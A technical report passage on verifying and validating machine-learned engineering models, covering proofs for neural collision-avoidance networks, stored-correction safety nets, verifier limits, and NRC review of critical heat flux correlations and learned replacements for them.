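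In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two simplified open-source versions of a collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. For the vertical system, they replaced a 1.22 GB table with nine small networks totalling 103 KB, which gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The networks cover only the case where the other aircraft flies level, while the table has 39 values for that aircraft's vertical speed. The comparable part of the table is therefore about 31 MB, so the compression is smaller than the full table size suggests.

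Advice that differs from the table in 5% of cases isn't necessarily dangerous. To find out, Julian and Kochenderfer analysed how whole encounters unfold:

1. Divide the range of encounters into cells, 653,600 for the vertical system.
2. Use a verifier to find every piece of advice that a network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later if the pilot follows any of that advice.
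4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If none of them contains a near collision, the system is safe.

The proof held for the vertical system when the pilot's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². The system may still be safe at 6 ft/s², because the method assumes that any advice possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reduces this imprecision by splitting only the cells in which the advice varies, and gives an upper limit on the probability of a collision instead of a yes-or-no answer.

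The result depended on the assumptions about the pilot as much as on the network. When the pilot took three seconds to respond, near collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made them unreachable. The computation also grew quickly, with step 2 taking 5.5 processor hours for the vertical system and 227 for the horizontal one, which needed 74 million cells.

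### Storing the network's errors

Another approach makes the compressed system agree with the table at every grid point. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) train a network on the whole table, run it on every grid point, and store the correct advice for each point it gets wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored there, or the network if there is none. A less accurate network therefore needs more corrections but is no less safe.

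| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but they acknowledge that their systems cover far fewer situations. A fairer comparison is with a plain table that stores only the best advice, since that is all the system returns. At one byte per grid point, this table would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks and corrections together. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than its plain table. The guarantee of agreement doesn't depend on the size.

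This guarantee depends on the table being finite. The team can check every grid point because there are only millions of them and the right answer to each is already known. Checking a surrogate the same way for a car described by 16 shape parameters, with just three values for each, would need 43 million CFD runs. A team that already had those runs would need the surrogate only to store the results.

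Rounding is the other difficulty. Suppose a team stores the exact strength of columns at every whole number of λ and requires 210 MPa. A column with λ = 71.4 rounds to 71, for which the stored strength is 210.1 MPa, so the system accepts it even though its true strength is 209.6 MPa. The error is small here but could be large on a coarse grid. Christensen and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only at the grid points and leave the space between them to future work. An earlier version, published in 2021 by Damour and others, used verifiers to prove the network's advice correct over whole boxes of inputs, and stored the boxes where the proof failed. That covers a continuous range of inputs, but it works because the table assigns a correct answer to each entire box, which a stress solver does not do.

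### How large a network a verifier can handle

In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, the winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

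The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a design team could verify. The largest network classifies photographs, and the properties to be proved for it concern small changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel. A design surrogate needs a proof over the full range of its design variables. The collision-avoidance networks are closer to that because their properties are stated over physical variables, but they have only 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

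It can be hard to prove how a network will respond to even small changes to an image. The same verifier left 5% of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, although the classifiers had been trained to be easy to verify. For the hardest network, it left 14% unsettled. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between handling large networks and always reaching an answer.

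Memory also limits what can be proved. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB. By sharing the weights between two graphics processors, they cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, and completed a proof for an image classifier with a few million parameters. The method's other working data then became the bottleneck.

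Verifiers also have bugs. The competition judged 94 of the fourth-place tool's results to be wrong or to lack a valid counterexample, compared with one of the winner's. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network rounds its calculations to a limited number of digits. If the limit is 200 MPa, a cautious team would prove a bound slightly below it and repeat the proof with a second tool.

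### Why a proof needs a range check

A user can still enter λ = 150 into a model whose proof covers only λ from 20 to 80. If a range check rejects such inputs, the guarantee applies to every design that the system accepts. Without the proof, the range check gives no reason to trust the predictions for those designs.

Suppose the column team runs the solver at λ = 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 80, and trains a surrogate that never overestimates strength between 20 and 80. Those 12 runs are enough to guarantee at least 211 MPa for columns with λ from 65 up to 70, and at least 205 MPa from 70 up to 75. Under the 210 MPa requirement, the best such surrogate accepts columns up to λ = 70 and needlessly rejects those between 70 and 71. The guarantee covers every column in the range, including the one an optimiser picks, so the search has no overestimates to exploit. Held-out tests and ordinary conformal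 intervals don't offer this protection.

The same surrogate could be dangerous outside the range. With the tanh activations that Gauffriau and colleagues use, its prediction might level off near 190 MPa at λ = 150. A column that fails at 88 MPa would then pass a 150 MPa requirement. The range check prevents this. It ignores gaps and corners, but that is safe here because the proof covers the whole box. The software has to enforce the check on the same variables, and in the same units, as the proof.

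Like the range check, the proof can't detect relation shift. If the steel arrives with a yield stress of 235 MPa instead of 250 MPa, a column with λ = 65 still passes both, but its true failure stress is 205 MPa.

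## What do regulators and standards ask of a learned model?

In a regulated industry, a team must also convince an outside reviewer that its model is good enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed models fitted to experimental data since it began work in 1975, because a limit on reactor power depends on them.

### Critical heat flux

Water carries heat away from the fuel rods in a reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, where the water stays mostly liquid, small bubbles form on the hottest rods and break away, and cooler water takes their place, which removes heat very efficiently. If the heat flux (the heat leaving each square metre of surface per second) rises too far, the bubbles crowd together and liquid no longer reaches the surface. In a boiling-water reactor, a thin film of water covers the rods, and too high a heat flux dries it out. The critical heat flux is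 the level at which either failure happens.

The fuel keeps producing heat at almost the same rate, so the surface gets hotter until the heat can escape through vapour. The temperature difference between surface and coolant is the heat flux divided by a heat transfer coefficient. For example, a flux of 1 MW/m² with a coefficient of 50,000 W/m² per degree produces a difference of 20 degrees. If the coefficient drops to 1,000, the difference becomes 1,000 degrees, and the metal around the fuel may weaken or melt.

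For pressurised-water reactors, engineers track the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

The lowest DNBR in the core must stay above a set limit, which caps the reactor's power. Overestimating the critical heat flux is a non-conservative error because it raises the calculated DNBR and makes the reactor look further from overheating than it is.

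The limit itself comes from the model's errors. NRC guidance for these reactors calls for a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the transition. Engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each validation test, so a ratio below 1 is an overestimate. If the ratios are normally distributed,

DNBR limit = 1 / (mean − k × standard deviation)

where k depends on the number of tests. Suppose the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.06. With 100 tests, k is 1.93 and the limit is 1.13. With only 10 tests, k is 2.91 and the limit rises to 1.21, so the operator has to run the reactor at lower power. Without the assumption of a normal distribution, a team can use the lowest ratio from 59 tests, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%).

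If the model predicts a critical heat flux of 2.0 MW/m², a limit of 1.13 permits fluxes up to 1.77 MW/m². A rod whose true critical heat flux is 1.6 MW/m² would overheat at permitted fluxes between 1.6 and 1.77 MW/m².

### The NRC staff's framework

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) describes how NRC staff judge models of the critical boiling transition, their term for changes such as bubble crowding and film dryout that sharply reduce heat transfer. The NRC issued the framework as a draft for public comment, and it describes 40 years of reviews rather than new rules. It applies whether or not anyone calls the models machine learning. Kaizer and colleagues treat a model as empirical even if the form of its equation is based on physics, and they say that engineers should not use it outside the range of its validation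 data.

They start from one goal, that the model can be trusted for its intended purpose, and divide it into three:

| Goal | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Experimental data | The test facility is credible, the measurements are accurate and the tests reproduce the conditions in the reactor |
| Model generation | The model has the necessary inputs and a logical form, and the team can explain how it set the coefficients |
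| Validation | The team has measured the model's error over its range of use and accounted for it |

They divide these goals further until evidence can support each one directly, and rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest. The final decision is yes or no, but the evidence needed depends on the use, with a reactor needing much more than a homework problem.

The second goal is less demanding than it may seem. Kaizer and colleagues say that, in the extreme case, even a model with guessed coefficients would be acceptable if the team had quantified its uncertainty. A neural network with thousands of unexplained weights could therefore qualify in principle. Its approval would depend mostly on the experiments and the measured errors.

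### Matching the data to the range of use

The application domain in this framework is a box, with a minimum and maximum for each input, that the software can check. The conditions that a reactor will actually meet, in normal operation and foreseeable disturbances, form a smaller and more complicated region inside the box, called the expected domain. One engineer described its shape as a "hyper-jelly bean". Kaizer and colleagues distinguish six kinds of region:

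| Region | Treatment | Does a range check flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered by data | Acceptable | no |
| Hole surrounded by data | Generally acceptable if small | no |
| Edge, only partly surrounded by data | Acceptable near the data; needs justification further out | no |
| Far from data, but the model is known to be conservative | Acceptable with that justification | no |
| Far from data, behaviour unknown | Engineers should not use the model there | no |
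| Outside the box | The software should report an error, and preferably stop | yes |

The long, thin floor beam in the first section (9 m span, 120 mm deep) belongs in the fifth row because its dimensions pass a range check but the data contain no similar beam.

To look for gaps, NRC reviewers have most often accepted a plot for every pair of inputs. Six inputs need 15 plots. These plots catch a missing combination of two inputs but can miss a combination of three. Suppose a team tests low and high values of pressure, flow and steam content in four combinations:

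| Pressure | Flow | Steam content |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| high | high | low |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |

Every two-input plot has points in all four corners, even though the team never tested all three inputs at high values together. The plots are also impractical for a car surrogate that takes 30,000 surface coordinates, because it would need about 450 million of them. Kaizer and colleagues knew of no quantitative method that accounts for every input at once. Density and nearest-neighbour detectors are candidates, but their results depend on how the team scales the inputs.

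Good coverage is not enough, because the error can also vary within a well-covered range. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tests have an average measured-to-predicted ratio of 1.01, and the other 100, all at one combination of low pressure and high flow, average 0.91. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. The pooled tests have a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.058, which gives a DNBR limit of about 1.11. Across all 1,000 tests, about 5% of the ratios are too low for this limit, as intended, but in the low-pressure, high-flow group about 40% are. A limit calculated from that group alone would be 1.23.

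Reviewers used to look for such corners by plotting the error against one input at a time. More recent reviews have used a method that examines up to three inputs together and tests suspicious groups statistically. Kaizer and colleagues report that this method has revealed several non-conservative sub-regions that needed further analysis or testing. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 14 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% even if all the data come from the same population. When a non-conservative sub-region is real, the team has to allow for more uncertainty there or apply the worst group's limit everywhere.

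### Validating the model as engineers will use it

A model of critical heat flux usually depends on a computer code that calculates the local conditions between the test assembly's rods from the flow and temperature measured at the water inlet. Changing that code can change the model's inputs even if the experiment is the same. The framework therefore calls for using the same code and settings in validation and in use, or measuring the error again. Teams that build surrogate models face a similar problem when they change a mesh or turbulence model.

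The comparison with experiment should also follow the procedure used for the reactor. A test assembly of 25 rods has 36 flow channels, and the code makes predictions at 48 heights in each, giving 1,728 predictions for one measured transition. Kaizer and colleagues describe the usual practice of taking the prediction where the DNBR is lowest, even if the transition occurred elsewhere, because engineers will have only the lowest DNBR to rely on in the reactor. The lowest DNBR tends to occur where the model underestimates the critical heat flux, so this choice is conservative, and the validation error includes its effect.

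The framework allows some extrapolation. Teams develop most of these models from steady-state experiments but apply them to changing conditions, such as a sudden loss of flow. For pressurised-water reactors, reviewers have accepted this with little or no direct experimental evidence, because experience suggests that the predictions are accurate or conservative and because suitable tests would be very difficult.

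### What learned models have achieved

In 2022, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up a task force on machine learning, whose first subject was a benchmark for critical heat flux. The benchmark's public dataset contains 24,579 measurements from 60 sources, all for water in evenly heated tubes. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) gives the root-mean-square percentage error on this benchmark as 66% for the Biasi correlation, a formula from 1967, and 36% for a widely used look-up table from 2006. Grosfilley and others had reduced the error to 12% with machine learning.

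The dataset contains a trap. It lists the steam quality at the tube's outlet, a measure of how much of the water has boiled, which follows from a heat balance:

quality = (4qL / (GD) − Δh) / h_fg

Here q is the critical heat flux, L the heated length, D the diameter and G the mass flux (the flow of water per unit area). Δh is the heat needed to bring a kilogram of the incoming water to boiling, and h_fg is the heat needed to turn it into steam. Rearranging gives

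q = GD (quality × h_fg + Δh) / (4L)

A model that receives all these inputs can recover the answer by arithmetic, without learning anything about boiling, and would score almost perfectly on a held-out test. But in use, the quality is calculated from the actual heat flux, so the model would simply return that heat flux, and the DNBR at the outlet would always be 1. Validating the model as engineers will use it would expose the mistake immediately. Cazzola and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the inlet conditions.

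Reusing training data for validation is another way to get a misleadingly low error. Kaizer and colleagues estimate that this reuse changes the uncertainty by 2 to 3% even for well-formed models, and say that reviewers have most often accepted a separate validation set. The difference can be much larger for flexible models. Zhao, Shirvan and colleagues (2019), in *On the prediction of critical heat flux*, trained a random forest on 1,865 measurements. Its error was 5.2% on the training data and 14% on held-out data.

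Zhao and colleagues also ran an early test of extrapolation. They trained forests on tube experiments with low mass flux and tested them on experiments with higher mass flux, which are expensive and difficult to run. They compared a forest on its own with two hybrids, in which the forest learns only a correction to an existing model. One hybrid corrected the look-up table, and the other a physics-based model by Liu and others.

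| Highest mass flux in training, kg/m²s | Forest alone | Table alone | Forest + table | Liu model alone | Forest + Liu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 12% | 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 27% | 12% | 8% | 34% | 17% |
| 800 | 38% | 12% | 12% | 32% | 28% |

A forest's output levels off beyond its training data. In a hybrid, only the correction levels off, and the existing model still responds to changes in flow. The hybrids did much better for this reason, but neither had to extrapolate completely, because the table and the Liu model were already valid at the higher flows. Most of the tube measurements had also been used to make the table. A hybrid would lose this advantage for a design that no existing model covers.

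In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained the Liu hybrid on narrow ranges of pressure and predicted results at other pressures. For a target of 15 MPa, training on data from anywhere between 4 and 14 MPa or between 16 and 19 MPa kept the error below 10%. For a target of 8 MPa, no training range did. Distance from the data therefore predicted the error poorly, and the team could discover this only because it already had measurements at the target pressures.

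### Learned models inside a reactor code

In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built three neural networks into CTF, a code that simulates the flow between fuel rods. One network predicts the critical heat flux directly, and the other two correct the Biasi and Bowring formulas for it. The team tested all three on 2,458 held-out measurements from the public dataset and on the Bennett experiments, a separate series of 224 tests published in 1967.

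| Model | Average error, held-out data | Largest error, held-out data | Average error, Bennett | Bennett tests more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6% | 4,630% | 9.5% | 45% |
| Bowring formula | 9.0% | 109% | 9.4% | 31% |
| Network alone | 3.3% | 68% | 7.8% | 28% |
| Network + Biasi | 5.5% | 4,446% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Network + Bowring | 2.9% | 607% | 6.1% | 21% |

The averages for the held-out data omit each model's 12 largest errors, and the results exclude simulations that failed to finish. For Bennett, the averages omit cases where a formula predicted zero.

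The hybrid with the lowest average error on held-out data had a largest error of 607%. Its prediction in that case was about seven times the measured value, since an underestimate could be at most 100% too low. The error occurred at a low critical heat flux, where the real margin is smallest for a given heat flux. Furlong and colleagues attribute the Biasi formula's huge errors to cases outside its range of validity, and the worst errors of the hybrid built on it appear to follow them. A hybrid therefore needs a domain check on the formula as well as on the network.

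The Bennett results are even more relevant to what counts as familiar. All of those tests lay inside the convex hull of the training data, in a densely covered part of it, yet the average error of the network alone more than doubled, and it tended to overestimate slightly. The measurements may account for part of the increase, because the temperature sensors were 8 to 30 cm apart and the exact place of the transition was uncertain. But the Biasi hybrid was off by only 3.6% on average in the same tests, so imprecise measurements probably don't explain all of it.

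The difference would affect how much power an operator could run a reactor at. If the network's reported root-mean-square errors, 5% on held-out data and 11% on Bennett, are treated as standard deviations around a mean ratio of 1, the DNBR limits are roughly 1.09 and 1.25. A team that relied on the held-out data would set the limit too low for the conditions in the Bennett tests. Under the NRC staff's framework, a reviewer would ask whether the two groups of results can be pooled.

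Cazzola and colleagues studied prediction intervals on the same public dataset. Bubble crowding and film dryout have very different statistics, so intervals that are right on average can be too narrow for one of them. They compared conformal prediction, which is applied after training, with networks that learn the width of their intervals during training. They conclude that conformal prediction gave rigorous calibration, while the learned widths adapted better to the different boiling regimes. Before training, they removed 1,707 measurements because the incoming water was already at or above boiling or the source was unreliable. Their conclusion applies to the remaining conditions, and a reviewer would expect the software to reject the excluded ones.

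### Design tools and software in service

The NRC staff's framework covers a calculation that engineers use to set a safety limit, which is close to what a design surrogate does. Most guidance in other industries covers other uses of machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for aviation, and the European space standards body, ECSS, issued a machine-learning handbook in 2024. Both are mainly about learned software that runs in a system in service, such as the taxiway-sign detector described earlier or the collision-avoidance networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which such software will operate and to show that the data represent them.

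Guidance for onboard software doesn't establish whether a surrogate that helps an engineer choose the thickness of a wing rib is accurate enough, because the surrogate isn't installed on the aircraft. The authority would normally examine the evidence for the finished rib instead. But the principle of matching the data to the conditions of use is easy to apply to the surrogate too.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, that works on the credibility of machine learning. Its chair, Kaizer, is the first author of the NRC framework. His conference presentation, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, proposes a framework for learned models that predict physical values. Most design surrogates, in any branch of engineering, are models of this kind. The proposed framework is not a published standard.

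Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the current data, as they do about elastic buckling in the column example. He also criticises frameworks that rely on experience and expert judgment, because they may miss new kinds of error. He proposes stating the basic conditions that any credible model must satisfy and examining each one. This would reveal a missing failure mode only if someone could find evidence about it.

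### What a reviewer would catch in a new design

Suppose a manufacturer proposes fuel with a new spacer grid, the metal frame that holds the rods apart and stirs the water. The pressure, flow and steam quality stay within the old model's limits, so the design passes a range check. But the new grid changes the critical heat flux under those same conditions. If the model has no input that describes the grid, this is a relation shift.

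A reviewer following the NRC framework would catch it, because one of the framework's goals is that the test assembly has grids like those in the reactor. The industry already works this way. General Electric, for example, has used separate versions of its model for successive fuel designs, GEXL10 for GE12 and GEXL14 for GE14. The equivalent for a car surrogate would be to simulate a sample of every new body type before trusting the surrogate's predictions for it, which is consistent with the evidence on fastbacks.

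New tests may go beyond what the test facility has done before. In his *Comments on NRC ML19073A249 Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, Yang (2019) notes that advanced grids tend to raise the critical heat flux, so experiments need higher power and perhaps more steam. He asks whether a facility checked under its old conditions is still reliable under the new ones, and notes that the draft framework gives no guideline on this. He also asks how a test assembly with a 5×5 array of rods should represent a real one with a 17×17 array. If the test assembly lets too much water reach the central rods, the measured critical heat flux will be too high, and a model that fits the measurements perfectly will have the same error.

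The framework is less helpful if the manufacturer used the model to choose the grid, because none of its goals concerns how many candidates the team considered. A search that compares thousands of grids and keeps the one with the highest predicted critical heat flux tends to select a grid whose critical heat flux the model overestimates. Choosing the lowest DNBR within one assembly has the opposite effect. New experiments on the chosen grid would remove most of the search's bias, as running the solver on a final design does.

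A review of the model would also miss hazards that the model has no output for, such as rod vibration and wear if the new grid stirs the water more strongly.
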